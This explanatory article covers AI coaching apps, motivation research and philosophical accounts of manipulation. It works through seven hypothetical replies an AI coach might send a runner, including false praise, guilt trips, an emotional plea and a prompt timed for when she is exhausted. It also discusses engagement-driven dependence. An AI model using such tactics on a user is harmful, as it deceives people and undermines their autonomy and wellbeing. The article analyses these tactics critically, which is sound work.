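# AI Coaches and Motivators: Where Encouragement Becomes Manipulation

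## AI coaches and the psychology of motivation

An AI coach is software designed to change a person's behaviour over weeks or months so that they reach a goal, such as finishing a race, passing an exam or sleeping better. Most now run on a language model, a program that has learned to converse from very large amounts of text. A typical AI coach sets goals with the person, tracks data on their progress, sends them messages and answers their questions. Human coaches, teachers and counsellors did all this long before software, and since the 1970s psychologists have run experiments on which methods keep people going.

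Google Health Coach is a current example from fitness and health. It left its preview phase on 19 May 2026 and comes with a $9.99 monthly subscription. Google says a new user starts with a conversation about goals, daily routine, equipment and injuries. The coach then draws on exercise and sleep records, nutrition and menstrual-cycle tracking, location, local weather and, in the United States, any medical records the user chooses to share. It suggests weekly targets, adapts each day's advice to the user's readiness and progress, and sends what Google calls "timely insights and nudges". The user can also ask it questions at any hour. The surrounding app is still changing, and Li (2026), in *Google Health 5.11 rolling out with Fitbit Air Health Guardian*, reported another large update in late October.

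Other AI coaches help with mental health, study and work. Therapy-style apps offer conversation for mental health or emotional support, whether or not a regulator counts them as treatment. Study coaches plan revision, set practice questions and try to keep students working. Workplace coaches comment on how someone does a paid job, and may serve the employer as well as the worker. These categories are loose because people also bring the same needs to general chatbots. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, count students who want homework help and people with mental health concerns among the ordinary users of language models.

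### Self-determination theory

Much of the research on coaching rests on self-determination theory, a theory of motivation that the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed over several decades. It began with experiments on how rewards, deadlines, surveillance and criticism affect people's interest in an activity. Interest tended to fall when people felt controlled or incompetent. It held up when they had some choice, heard positive feedback and dealt with someone who acknowledged their point of view. To explain these results, Ryan and Deci (2017), in *Self-Determination Theory*, propose three basic psychological needs.

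Autonomy is the need to act in ways one endorses. It differs from independence, because a runner who hands her whole training plan to a coach still acts autonomously if she does so willingly and the plan fits what she cares about. Competence is the need to feel effective and to get better at things. It suffers when tasks are too hard, when negative feedback is pervasive, and when criticism targets the person or compares them with others. Relatedness is the need for connection, both to be cared for and to matter to others. Ryan and Deci mean "need" literally, and compare the three to vitamin C, whose absence causes scurvy even in people who don't value vitamins.

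The evidence for the three needs in exercise is uneven. Teixeira, Carraça and colleagues (2012), in *Exercise, physical activity, and self-determination theory*, reviewed 66 studies of adults outside competitive sport. In simple correlations, a sense of competence was associated with more exercise in 12 of 13 samples, autonomy in only half, and relatedness in 38%. The link with relatedness disappeared in all four samples where the analysis controlled for other factors. Of the three needs, competence therefore has the best-supported association with regular exercise, at least as far as questionnaires can measure these things.

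The other half of the theory concerns people's reasons for acting. Ryan and Deci distinguish kinds of motivation and order them by how fully the person endorses the reason for acting. Older theories dealt mostly with how much motivation a person had.

| Kind of motivation | What moves the person | A runner's version |
|---|---|---|
| Amotivation | Nothing; the person sees no point or no chance of success | "I can't see why I'd bother." |
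| External regulation | Reward or punishment from someone else | "I get a discount if I log three runs a week." |
| Introjected regulation | Guilt, shame, or pride that depends on performance | "I'd feel like a failure if I stayed in." |
| Identified regulation | An outcome the person values | "It keeps me healthy, and I care about that." |
| Integrated regulation | A value that fits with the person's other values | "Looking after my body is part of how I want to live." |
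| Intrinsic motivation | Interest and enjoyment | "I like being out by the river at six." |

External and introjected regulation count as controlled motivation, and the three kinds below them as autonomous motivation. In introjected regulation, a person has taken in someone else's demand without fully accepting it and now enforces it on themselves. *Exercise unveiled*, a study of exercise during the COVID-19 pandemic, describes the usual form in this setting, which is working out to reduce guilt and embarrassment or to improve self-image. This can look like commitment because nobody else is visibly applying pressure, but Ryan and Deci report that it typically comes with tension and inner conflict. It can also be pleasant, since people may exercise to gain approval and feel self-important as well as to avoid shame, and the theory classes both motives as introjected.

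People mix these motives. The same person may enjoy running, value her health and dread her sister's remarks about her weight.

### Why the source of motivation matters for persistence

In theory, external pressure works only as long as someone applies it, so a runner who trains for a discount has little reason to continue once the discount ends. Guilt can drive behaviour even when nobody is watching, but it makes the activity unpleasant, and people tend to give up unpleasant activities. People who have their own reasons to act don't need supervision. Deci and Ryan (2008) summarised the research as showing that autonomous motivation predicts persistence and adherence, and also helps performance, especially on complex or creative tasks. *Perceived support from AI health tools and exercise adherence among university students* applies the same reasoning to software. By that reasoning, confidence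 alone may not keep students exercising, so support should work best when it also helps them make the goal their own.

Teixeira and colleagues found the expected pattern. In analyses that considered the different motives together, valuing the results of exercise was associated with doing more of it in 74% of samples, and enjoying it in 62%. Introjected motives were associated with more exercise in 30% of samples and showed no association in 65%. External pressure was associated with less exercise in 43% of samples and with more in none. They also found tentative evidence that valuing the results matters more for starting to exercise, and enjoyment more for continuing long term.

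Most of those studies measured motives and exercise at a single point in time, so they can't show whether enjoyment keeps people running or whether running for a year makes people enjoy it. The review's best evidence on which causes which comes from a trial of 239 overweight women. They attended about 30 weekly group sessions designed to support the three needs, and the researchers then followed them for two more years. The programme increased exercise, and its effect at 24 months came through the women's autonomous motivation, not their controlled motivation. That analysis relied on the women's own reports of how much they exercised.

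Autonomous motivation only weakly predicted actual gym attendance in *Tell Me What You've Done, and I'll Predict What You'll Do* (Cid, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 2,180 gym members about their motivation and counted their card check-ins for the six months before and the six months after. The motivational model explained 6% of the differences in later attendance by one of the paper's figures and 9.2% by another. Once the researchers added past attendance, the model explained 64%, and motivation no longer had a significant direct effect.

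The study's design limits what this result can show. Cid and colleagues included only members who had come at least weekly, with no more than one lapse, in both half-years. That excluded people who quit, though quitting is where one would most expect the source of motivation to make a difference. The questionnaire also came after the first six months of check-ins, so people who reported good reasons for training may have acquired those reasons by training. Still, habit appears to be the main reason people who already train keep going, which is a useful corrective for any coach, human or artificial, that assumes one well-chosen message decides whether someone continues.

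Ziems and colleagues describe Bloom, a research app in which a language model, presented as a cartoon bee, coaches people on physical activity. For four weeks, 54 people used either Bloom or a version without the language model. Those with the language model spent about five times as long in the app. They also came to believe more strongly that activity was good for them, enjoyed exercise more and were easier on themselves after missing a goal. Average physical activity was about the same in both groups. Four weeks may be too short for changed attitudes to affect behaviour, and 54 people are too few to detect a modest effect. But time spent with a coach, motivation and exercise are separate measures, and a coach can increase the first two without increasing the third.

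### Coaching styles and motivational interviewing

Researchers can use self-determination theory to describe coaches as well as the people they coach. A coach who supports autonomy tries to see the other person's perspective, acknowledges their feelings, explains the reasons for requests and leaves room for choice. Such a coach can still set a demanding schedule. In *Using bifactor exploratory structural equation modeling to examine global and specific factors*, Stenling, Ivarsson and colleagues (2015) treat clear expectations and useful feedback as another kind of support, which they call structure.

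Coaches with a controlling style put pressure on athletes. Stenling and colleagues list four strategies that earlier researchers identified in sport: using rewards and praise as leverage, withdrawing attention or affection when the athlete disappoints, intimidating the athlete, and intruding on life outside the sport. A coach can use all of these except intimidation without raising their voice. *The Influence of the Coach's Autonomy Support and Controlling Behaviours on Motivation*, a study of young soccer players, gives examples of the statements that athletes rate, including "My coach pays me less attention if I have displeased him/her" and one about a coach who praises players only to make them train harder.

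Athletes' ratings of supportive and controlling coaching also follow different patterns. When Stenling and colleagues analysed ratings from 277 floorball players, autonomy support, structure and personal involvement largely merged into one overall impression of a supportive coach. Male ice hockey players' ratings of controlling behaviour also had a common core, but some of the separate strategies remained distinguishable, which suggests that athletes can partly tell different kinds of pressure apart.

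The effect of a coach's style on well-being is harder to establish. Rato Barrio, Ley and colleagues (2021), in *Mental Well-Being or Ill-Being through Coaching in Adult Grassroots Sport*, reviewed 52 studies and found that autonomy-supportive coaching was consistently associated with satisfied basic needs and better mental health. However, 33 of the studies collected data at only one point in time, and only one was a randomised trial. The association could also arise because happier athletes rate the same coach more kindly, or because coaches find it easier to offer choices to athletes who are doing well.

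In motivational interviewing, a method from counselling, the practitioner draws out the client's own reasons for change, mostly by asking and listening, and avoids arguing for the change or giving unsolicited advice. The health experts whose interviews shaped GPTCoach, Beebo's underlying coach, described their place as "in the passenger seat", where they help clients work out their own goals and obstacles. The method overlaps with autonomy support, but an autonomy-supportive coach may explain why tomorrow's run matters, while a motivational interviewer would rather hear the runner explain it. Ziems and colleagues note that a standard chatbot, by contrast, tends to give recommendations as soon as someone mentions a problem.

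### Mara and seven replies

Mara, a hypothetical runner, is training for a half marathon with an AI coach and has missed two runs. At 10 pm she tells the coach, without giving a reason, that she may skip tomorrow's as well. She could be tired, injured, bored with the plan, or ashamed of the runs she has already missed, and the coach cannot tell which from its data on her sleep and mileage.

The seven replies below each try to motivate her in a different way. Any of them might get her out of the door in the morning. It is hard to say whether a given reply manipulates her, because philosophers disagree about what manipulation is.

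1. A question about her reasons: "What made you want to run this race when you signed up?"
2. A guilt message: "That would be three in a row. You promised yourself you wouldn't do this again."
3. False praise: "You've been one of the most consistent runners I coach this month."
4. A one-sided argument: four good reasons to run tomorrow, all of them true, with no mention of anything that speaks for a day's rest.
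5. A plea from a coach to which she has become attached after months of daily conversation: "I look forward to our mornings. Please don't leave me on my own tomorrow."
6. A prompt timed for when she is weakest: no answer at 10 pm, then a message at 11.40, when her past records show that she is tired and agrees to almost anything: "Tap once to commit to 6 am."
7. A message on behalf of her employer, which pays for the app: "Your team is 12 kilometres short of this month's wellness target. Tomorrow's run would count."

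## What makes an influence manipulative

Philosophers usually place manipulation between two clearer kinds of influence. In rational persuasion, one person gives another reasons and leaves the decision to her. In coercion, one person leaves another no acceptable alternative, usually by threatening her. A coach can get Mara out running without doing either, for instance by flattering her. But not everything in this middle ground is manipulation, so a definition has to exclude some of it while still covering guilt trips. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, last revised March 2026) gives the example of dressing up for an interview. One good suit is almost no evidence of what a candidate is like from day to day, yet few people would call wearing it manipulative.

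Most definitions of manipulation were meant for interactions between people, so it is simplest to imagine first that a human coach sends Mara the seven replies, then ask what changes when the sender is software.

### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, whose 2019 work shaped the debate about online technology, define manipulation as hidden influence. On this view, someone manipulates Mara by influencing her in a way that she isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The 11.40 prompt fits this definition well, because Mara sees a message about 6 am but can't tell that the coach waited until she was tired enough to agree. The definition also separates manipulation from coercion, because a threat works only if the person threatened notices it.

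But some guilt trips are completely open. *(Online) manipulation* (Klenk, 2021) discusses a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a holiday in New York, which her father thinks is too dangerous. All weekend he tells her how sick with fear her parents will be, and she cancels. Janice can see what he is doing, but most people would still say that he manipulated her. Mara can also see why the coach has brought up her promise.

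Klenk also has an objection that doesn't depend on anyone's reaction to Janice. If manipulation must stay hidden, it stops being manipulation as soon as the target sees through it. A car salesman who plays on every buyer's pride would not be manipulating the one who notices, although he treats them all the same way. The definition also shifts responsibility towards the target, so teaching people to spot tricks starts to look like a complete remedy. Under this definition, a coaching app could keep sending guilt messages without being manipulative, as long as its maker labelled them as guilt messages.

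Some defenders reply that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden. But a teenager who nags for a new phone doesn't hide what he wants. Defenders could also reclassify open guilt trips as mild coercion, an option Jongepier and Klenk (2022) mention in *Online manipulation*. That seems hard to justify in Mara's case, since ignoring the message causes her only some discomfort.

### Trickery

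In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) bases his account of manipulation on the idea of leading someone astray. He pictures a person as having three "psychological levers", for belief, desire and emotion, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and the person should attend to the ones that matter for the decision. Desires should follow her own judgement about what she has most reason to do. Emotions should suit the facts and draw her attention to what is important. Manipulating her means trying to move a lever away from its ideal setting. Barnhill's version adds that the result is typically not in her interest.

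False praise is clearly manipulative, because the coach tries to make Mara believe something untrue. The one-sided argument is less obvious, since all four reasons are true. But Noggle also counts deliberately leaving out relevant information as manipulation, so the coach manipulates Mara if he knows of a good reason to rest and keeps it from her. The plea resembles one of Noggle's examples, in which Hansel sulks because it is Gretel's turn to choose a restaurant. He tells her nothing false, but he uses her sympathy to make his preference count for more than it should. A coach who begs Mara not to leave him on his own does the same, since his loneliness has little to do with whether her legs need a day off.

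The ideal settings are whatever the influencer believes them to be. Noggle compares this with lying, since someone who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat is wrong but isn't a liar. Likewise, a coach who honestly thinks Mara ought to feel bad about three missed runs doesn't manipulate her by making her feel bad. A coach who thinks that much guilt is excessive but uses it anyway is manipulating her, even if the two coaches send identical messages. Noggle calls the sincere version "non-rational counselling" and accepts that it can still be pushy or cruel. He admits that his account makes manipulation very hard to detect, because an observer would have to know how guilty the coach thinks Mara should feel. He concludes that it is more useful to ask people to examine their own intentions than to set up a system of blame.

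Nagging is harder to explain as trickery. Suppose the coach sends a reminder every ten minutes until Mara agrees to run. She believes nothing false, her irritation is reasonable, and she gives in to stop the reminders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups nagging with peer pressure and emotional blackmail as tactics that seem manipulative without clearly involving trickery.

Influence can also be manipulative when it relies on true statements and good arguments. *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) describes a man who plans to tell a woman an enormous lie in two months. To earn her trust, he spends those months giving her sensible advice and sound arguments, but then he has to leave the country and never tells the lie. Everything he told her was true and she had good reason to believe it, but Gorin thinks he was manipulating her all along. A coach who gave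 his runners excellent free advice all spring so that they would buy a worthless supplement in the summer would be doing something similar from the first week.

### Pressure

Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, in a 1986 book on informed consent, describe a doctor who makes clear that he or she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best course and could refuse without overwhelming difficulty, but refusing would be awkward, so he takes it to stay on good terms. Faden, Beauchamp and King class this as manipulation because the doctor applies more pressure than a persuader but less than a coercer. Nagging and guilt messages easily fit this description.

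The employer's message also applies pressure, but partly in a different way. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) distinguishes changing someone's state of mind from changing their situation. In its example, a psychiatric clinic turns a man away. He climbs a water tower, the police talk him down and bring him back, and the clinic's admitting officer now has to take him in. The officer believes nothing false, but his options have changed. An employer who sets a team target does something similar on a small scale. Once the target exists, skipping a run really does let colleagues down, and the employer only has to point this out.

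Good coaches also apply pressure. A coach might tell a runner, "You signed up for four runs a week and you've done one. If you skip tomorrow, we should talk about a slower goal." That is uncomfortable to read, and some runners pay a coach for this. Most philosophers who write about pressure claim that pressure short of coercion is enough to make an influence manipulative, though not that all manipulation involves pressure. The stern coach is a counterexample because this pressure isn't manipulative.

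Several proposals narrow it. Joel Rudinow proposed in 1978 that pressure is manipulative only when someone aims it at a weakness they suppose will leave the target unable to resist. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver say influence becomes manipulative when the influencer stops trying to convince in good faith and starts engineering agreement. Patricia Greenspan thinks wrongful manipulation breaks the terms of the particular relationship. Each proposal can clear the stern coach, who states a real consequence, leaves Mara able to answer, and does what she hired him to do. Each also gives grounds to object if the same coach knows that Mara can't bear disapproval and turns cold on her after a bad week.

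The three definitions lead to different verdicts on most of the seven replies.

| Reply to Mara | Hidden influence? | Trickery? | Pressure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about her reasons | No | No | No |
| Guilt message | No, she can see it | If the coach thinks the guilt is excessive | Yes |
| False praise | Yes | Yes | No |
| One-sided argument | Yes, unless she notices the gap | If the coach knows of a reason to rest | No |
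| Plea from the coach | No, its aim is plain | Yes | Yes |
| Timed prompt | Yes | If the coach expects her to agree against her better judgement | No, she can ignore it at no cost |
| Employer's message | No | No, if the shortfall is real | Yes |

None of the replies counts as manipulation in all three columns. Rudinow and others have therefore joined the definitions with an "or", so that either deceiving someone or playing on a weakness qualifies. This covers more cases, but it doesn't explain why two such different things should both be called manipulation.

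### Mistakes, carelessness and matters of degree

Noggle (2025) argues in *Manipulation* that trickery and pressure are both manipulative because each gets another person to make a mistake. Trickery produces a faulty belief or emotion. Pressure, he says, works through weakness of will (akrasia), which means acting against one's own judgement about what is best. When Mara gives in to the tenth reminder, she still thinks she ought to rest, but she runs to make the messages stop. On this account, the stern coach isn't manipulating Mara if she judges that she should run and merely dreads the alarm, because the pressure doesn't lead her into a mistake.

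Manipulative pressure may not always depend on weakness of will. The patient with the disapproving doctor may have thought it over and sensibly decided that a good relationship was worth a pill. In that case the pressure worked, but he made no mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the further worry that people often experience manipulation as a violation, which the badness of making a mistake may not explain.

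Other philosophers look at how the influencer chose the method. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk argues that manipulators are negligent. A manipulator wants someone to do something but doesn't choose the method for its power to show that person her own reasons for doing it. The test is whether the influencer would have used the same method even if it had revealed no reasons. Klenk allows that emotions and pictures, as well as arguments, can help people see a reason. In his earlier paper, he applies the idea to Headspace, a meditation app that sends users reminders called Mindful Moments. The reminders are manipulative if the designers would have sent anything that kept people using the app, but not if the designers chose them because they help people see why they might want to pause.

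On this view, the wording of a reply can't show whether it manipulates Mara. A coach who asks what made her sign up, but only because questions get people to run more often than orders do, is manipulating her, even though any counsellor would approve of the question. Klenk accepts that a politician who gives good arguments for protecting the environment purely because they win votes is manipulative too. He also accepts that a great deal of ordinary selling is manipulative, along with much of what parents do with small children. He doesn't think manipulation is wrong by definition, so calling a coach manipulative doesn't establish whether anyone should object.

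Cohen (2025) abandons a strict definition and instead uses the metaphor of operating a person as if she were a machine. Influences fit this metaphor better when they exploit a psychological vulnerability, when the person can't see how they work, when they have effects she doesn't want, and when they depart from what one would expect in the situation. No single feature is decisive. The 11.40 prompt has several of these features, the question about Mara's reasons has hardly any, and the guilt message is somewhere in between.

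Cohen also denies that manipulation is typically bad. People often use small non-rational influences to calm each other's insecurities or get past an awkward moment, and he thinks the extreme cases have given manipulation a bad reputation. On this view, a coach who tells a silly joke to a terrified beginner on the start line manipulates her a little and does nothing wrong. Noggle disagrees, and a 2026 special issue of the Journal of Practical Ethics on the debate includes their replies to each other. In everyday speech, "manipulative" is a criticism. Anyone who adopts Cohen's broader use of the word still has to work out which manipulations are wrong.

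### Software without intentions

An AI coach might send the 11.40 prompt because an algorithm tried many messages at many times of day and kept the ones that led to logged runs. This can happen without anyone at the company deciding to exploit tired people.

Noggle's 1996 account cannot count this as manipulation, because it requires an intention to lead someone astray. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner 2024) uses that label for accounts that define manipulation by what the influencer intends. On such accounts the software is at most a tool, and if the people behind it had no bad intention, nobody manipulated Mara. That is hard to accept when the same prompt would count as manipulation if a human coach had picked the moment on purpose. The intention requirement is doubtful even for people. Kate Manne describes Joan, a woman who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who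 neglect her. The gifts make them feel guilty, and Joan seems to be manipulating them, though she has no conscious intention of doing so.

Definitions based on what happens to the person are easier to apply to software. An influence can be hidden from Mara or put pressure on her, whatever produced it. Some supporters of the trickery view use an objective standard that requires only that the belief be false, so automated false praise qualifies. Noggle's newer account can also apply if the question is how an influence works rather than what anyone intended. Cohen treats intention as one feature among several, so software can come close to the clear cases without it.

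Klenk's view is harder to apply to AI, since caring about someone's reasons seems to be a state of mind. In 2021 Klenk suspected that machines might be unable to avoid manipulation, because most AI systems couldn't grasp causes, let alone reasons. Language models have weakened that argument, since a current model can set out Mara's reasons for running tomorrow and for staying in bed. But this ability doesn't explain why a coaching system sends one message rather than another. It may do so because its developers rewarded it for completed runs.

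A related proposal in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds that software is manipulative when the people who built it took too little care to keep it from using manipulative methods. This is probably the most useful version for coaching apps, because an outsider can find out whether a company tested its coach for guilt trips and false urgency, while there may be no fact about what the program intended.

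### How wrong manipulation is

Suppose Mara shows signs of heatstroke on a long run and ignores every warning. The coach falsely tells her that her watch has stopped recording and the run won't count, and she stops at once.

If manipulation is always wrong, then the coach acted wrongly. Few philosophers hold this view, because it would also forbid an interrogator from tricking a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. A more moderate view is that manipulation is "pro tanto" wrong, meaning wrong unless something outweighs it. On this view, the coach did the right thing overall, but the deception still counted against what it did, and if one more honest sentence would have stopped Mara, the coach should have tried that first.

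Manipulation might instead be only presumptively, or "prima facie", wrong. That presumption can disappear completely, leaving no reason even to prefer an honest method. A footballer who feints to the left and an actor who plays on an audience's feelings have done nothing that needs an excuse. Marcia Baron defends a view on which the presumption sometimes disappears and, where it doesn't, other considerations can still outweigh the wrong. Noggle holds that manipulation is always presumptively immoral but that extreme situations can justify it.

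If manipulation is wrong unless stronger reasons outweigh it, a coach who could get Mara to run by honest means has no excuse for manipulating her. Even a coach who couldn't would need a better justification than one missed run.

People object to manipulation even when it does them good, so harmful outcomes can't fully explain why it is wrong. The way someone influences a person can itself be a harm, called process harm, even when there is no outcome harm. Many philosophers think manipulation is wrong because it reduces a person's autonomy or treats them as a thing to operate. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation isn't wrong in itself, but only when it infringes some other right.

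### When the runner asks for pressure

Mara might have told the coach in January that she would make excuses and asked it not to accept them. If she didn't, the coach is still holding her to her decision to enter the race. Either way, the pressure tonight seems to support her own choice.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a more serious case of the second sort, in which a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. It is hard to accuse him of undermining her autonomy when he is defending a choice she made autonomously. Still, it seems that he should have used an honest method if he could find one. Perhaps he reduced her control in the moment while protecting her control over her life as a whole. Massimo Renzo takes the stricter view that someone who manipulates you towards your own goal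 still imposes an end on you, namely that you reach it, and doesn't treat you as free to decide whether to keep pursuing it.

Gorin is more permissive. He imagines a doctor treating a severely depressed patient who can't bring herself to make the choice that fits her own considered judgement. The doctor words the options to steer her towards it. Gorin calls this manipulation but finds nothing wrong with it, because the patient isn't sufficiently responsive to reasons at the time and has good reason, from her own point of view, to make the choice.

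The second reason may apply to Mara, but the first almost certainly doesn't. Being tired at ten in the evening is nothing like severe depression, and she may be responding to something the coach can't see, such as a sore shin she didn't know about in January. Her earlier decision therefore has some authority over excuses but much less over new facts. Noggle's idea of induced mistakes supports the same distinction. A firm push helps Mara act on her own judgement if she still thinks she should run, but it may get her to act against that judgement if she has changed her mind for a good reason. A coach who doesn't know which is the case has to ask before pushing.

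It also matters what she agreed to. A request for pressure plainly covers reminders and blunt questions, and it might cover some guilt. It doesn't obviously cover lies, although a runner can agree even to a specific deception, such as her coach understating the distance left so that she doesn't give up early. Ticking "Do whatever it takes" on a sign-up screen is much weaker consent, because someone ticking it in January is unlikely to be picturing a prompt timed for when she is exhausted.

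If Mara can change her mind at 10 pm and cancel the arrangement with a word, the coach can do very little to hold her to it, but if she can't cancel, the coach is overriding an adult's refusal. One workable compromise is to agree beforehand that the coach will challenge her first no and accept her second, and that pain or illness ends the discussion.

### Four tests

Barnhill has suggested that in practical ethics, agreeing on a definition of manipulation often matters less than identifying what bothers people about an influence and asking whether it is a problem. Four simple tests roughly follow this approach. Each identifies something important but has counterexamples.

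One test for manipulation is whether the influence would still work if the coach explained it. False praise would stop working immediately, and the timed prompt probably would too. But the test can miss manipulation. Janice's father could explain his whole strategy to her and she might still cancel the trip. As Noggle notes, nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips can succeed even when the target knows what is happening. The test can also rule out harmless influences. The joke on the start line might stop working if the coach announced that it was meant to lower the runner's heart rate.

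The second test is whether the person can refuse or leave. It is good at detecting coercion, and it matters a great deal when an employer pays for the app. But it often misses manipulation, which usually relies on the target making her own choice. Mara can ignore the false praise, argue with it or delete the app, but the coach has still deceived her. The patient with the disapproving doctor could also have refused.

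Whether an influence is manipulative doesn't depend simply on whose interest it serves. Klenk describes a marketer who puts up a poster listing the real benefits of a new medicine. The marketer may not care at all about the people who read it, but an accurate poster doesn't manipulate them. By the same reasoning, the message about the team's 12 kilometres isn't manipulative merely because the employer gains from it. Janice's father, by contrast, manipulated his daughter even though he was trying to keep her safe.

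Finally, a person's later approval is a poor test of whether an influence was manipulative. A student whose teacher manipulates her into taking a course may be grateful if it opens up a career and teaches her to think more critically, but the teacher still manipulated her. Later approval depends heavily on how things turn out. Mara might forgive any amount of false praise once she has a medal, and resent an honest argument if she turned her ankle on the run. The influence can also shape how the person judges it. A runner whose coach has spent a year teaching her to feel guilty about rest days may sincerely thank the coach for it.

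## Drawing out a person's own reasons

The question about Mara's reasons was the only one of the seven replies that was not manipulation under any of the three main definitions. Researchers have built AI coaches around such questions, using motivational interviewing.

A standard chatbot gives advice too quickly for this kind of conversation. In *GPTCoach*, Jörke, Sapkota and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4, given ordinary instructions, did this and also drifted off the subject. They built GPTCoach to correct both faults. It conducts the opening conversation of Active Choices, a Stanford exercise counselling programme that human coaches usually deliver by phone.

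### How the software conducts an interview

GPTCoach answers each message by making several calls to the language model, each with its own instructions, and passing the results from one call to the next. Engineers call this a prompt chain.

The chain first sets the topic. The conversation covers topics in a fixed order, including past experience, barriers, motivation and goals, and the developers wrote instructions for each. One call checks whether the coach has finished the current topic, and the program moves to the next only if it has.

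Another call then picks one of 11 reply strategies, which the developers adapted from a manual for coding motivational interviews. For example, the coach can ask a question, affirm something about the user, raise a concern, or give advice after asking permission. It can also offer a reflection, which restates what the user has said or implied, such as "You're looking for a more relaxed environment." Once the strategy is chosen, a further call writes the reply. Finally, the program checks whether the user's health data would improve the reply and, if so, fetches the data and shows a chart.

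Suppose Mara's coach works this way. Mara writes at 10 pm that she may skip tomorrow's run, and the program selects a question: "What's making tomorrow feel like one to skip?" She answers that she is worn out and her shin has been sore since Sunday, but she doesn't want to be the one who drops out. The program then selects a reflection: "You're tired and your shin hurts, and it still matters to you to get to the start line." Mara agrees. The coach asks, "Would it be all right if I suggested something?" When she says yes, it suggests resting tomorrow, trying twenty easy minutes on Thursday if the shin has stopped hurting, and having someone look at it if it hasn't.

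Real conversations with GPTCoach contained much less reflection than this. Jörke and colleagues had 16 people talk to it for up to an hour, then hired six trained coders to classify what it did. Questions made up 33% of the coded behaviours, giving information 31%, reflections only about 4%, and statements emphasising the client's autonomy 0.3%. Another 6.7% was persuasion without permission, mostly late in the conversation, when the coach had moved on to giving advice. The paper reports that 93% of the behaviour was consistent with the method or neutral, which is accurate but counts all the information-giving as neutral.

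The participants still liked it, rating it 4.8 out of 5 on average for making them feel supported, and most didn't feel that it gave unwanted advice. Some found the questions overwhelming, and several wanted firmer direction. One said she was asking for a "taskmaster" but would want kindness when she already felt she hadn't done enough.

### The Bloom field study

A single session can't show whether any of this makes people more active. *Bloom* (Jörke, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports the four-week trial mentioned earlier, which tested an extended version of GPTCoach inside a phone app. The coach, Beebo, checks in weekly, carries summaries of past conversations into new ones and is available to chat at any time. The app also has a weekly exercise plan, charts, notifications and a garden on the user's lock screen, where a flower grows as they complete the week's plan.

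The 54 participants owned an Apple Watch, did little or moderate exercise and were at least considering more. The researchers randomly assigned 26 to Bloom and 28 to a control version without the language model. The control version kept the plan, the garden and the notification schedule, but its notifications came from templates and users built their plans from a menu. It asked the same reflective questions as Beebo and let users type answers, but did nothing with them. Both groups therefore had to put their reasons into words, and the trial tested what a responsive coach and personalised plans and messages add to that.

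| Measure | Bloom | Same app without a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Share getting 150 minutes of activity a week, before and during the study | 31% to 74% | 41% to 71% |
| Belief that their current activity benefits their health (5-point scale) | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| Enjoyment of exercise (5-point scale) | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| Satisfaction with their activity level (5-point scale) | +1.4 | +1.0 |
| Confidence in their ability to exercise regularly | No change | No change |
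| Share of planned exercise completed | 87% | 83% |
| Time in the app on day 1 | 428 seconds | 126 seconds |
| Time in the app on day 28 | 146 seconds | 12 seconds |

Both groups became more active. On average, participants walked 1,680 more steps a day than in the previous three months and exercised for 13 more minutes. It is hard to know how much of this the apps caused, because every participant had volunteered, received payment and knew researchers could see their data. The study also ran in May and June, so better weather may have helped.

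The language model gave no clear advantage in activity. The control group had the larger average increase on all four watch measures, but the Bloom group's activity held up better from week to week. Neither difference was close to statistical significance, and Jörke and colleagues estimate that detecting a small effect would have taken hundreds of participants.

The differences in attitude are more encouraging, but the evidence for them is weaker than the paper's abstract implies. The researchers asked many survey questions without strong predictions and, sensibly, ran no significance tests. The two groups differed by a tenth of a point in enjoyment. They differed more in how far people saw themselves as physically active, which rose by 0.8 points with Bloom and 0.3 without it. The finding about self-compassion comes from interviews, in which Bloom users more often described forgiving themselves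 for a missed session. One Bloom user described the coach as "persistent but not aggressive".

When the interviewers asked what had kept them accountable, people in both groups mostly named the weekly plan, the notifications and the garden. "If I don't schedule a date and time, it doesn't happen," one Bloom user said. Beebo was most useful for changing the plan when it rained or someone's foot hurt. A few people wanted more of a push. One complained that Beebo accepted whatever he proposed, which a good trainer wouldn't do, and another felt it was talking him out of exercising.

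The extra time Bloom users spent in the app might be good if talking through a setback keeps people going, but it could also mean they needed more help from their phones to do the same amount of exercise. Alberts argues in *Designing to Minimise Rather than Maximise Dependence on Behaviour Change Technologies* that developers in this field typically try to maximise engagement when they should help people build capacities that last after the programme ends. Four weeks of data with no follow-up can't show which explanation fits Bloom.

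Jörke and colleagues share part of this concern. Bloom users often spoke of notifications as coming from Beebo, and many said chatting with it felt like talking to a person, although they knew it was software. The researchers think this helped people stay accountable, but warn that it may also encourage emotional attachment or overreliance, which could weaken people's confidence and their own motivation. They suggest engaging people in other ways too, such as through the garden or support from other people. They don't propose making Beebo as impersonal as possible, since that might lose the benefits too.

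### Aimi and WHOOP Coach

Bloom's control group had no coach, so the trial couldn't show how a language model compares with other ways of conducting the interview. In 2026, Shenoi, Li and colleagues compared three methods in *Structured Large Language Model Workflows for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change*. Their own system, Aimi, runs on the Llama 3.3 model. It takes the client through four stages: building trust, agreeing on a direction, drawing out reasons for change, and planning. Before each reply, it checks which stage the conversation has reached and plans what to say.

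Eighteen adults each had three text conversations of about 20 minutes, one with Aimi, one with a human coach and one with an older, scripted kind of chatbot that offers answers to click. An expert in motivational interviewing then coded the transcripts. Aimi made 0.84 reflections per question, compared with 0.62 for the human and 0.25 for the scripted chatbot. A larger share of Aimi's questions were open than the human's. The expert gave Aimi and the human the same median overall mark, 4 out of 7, which means average competence.

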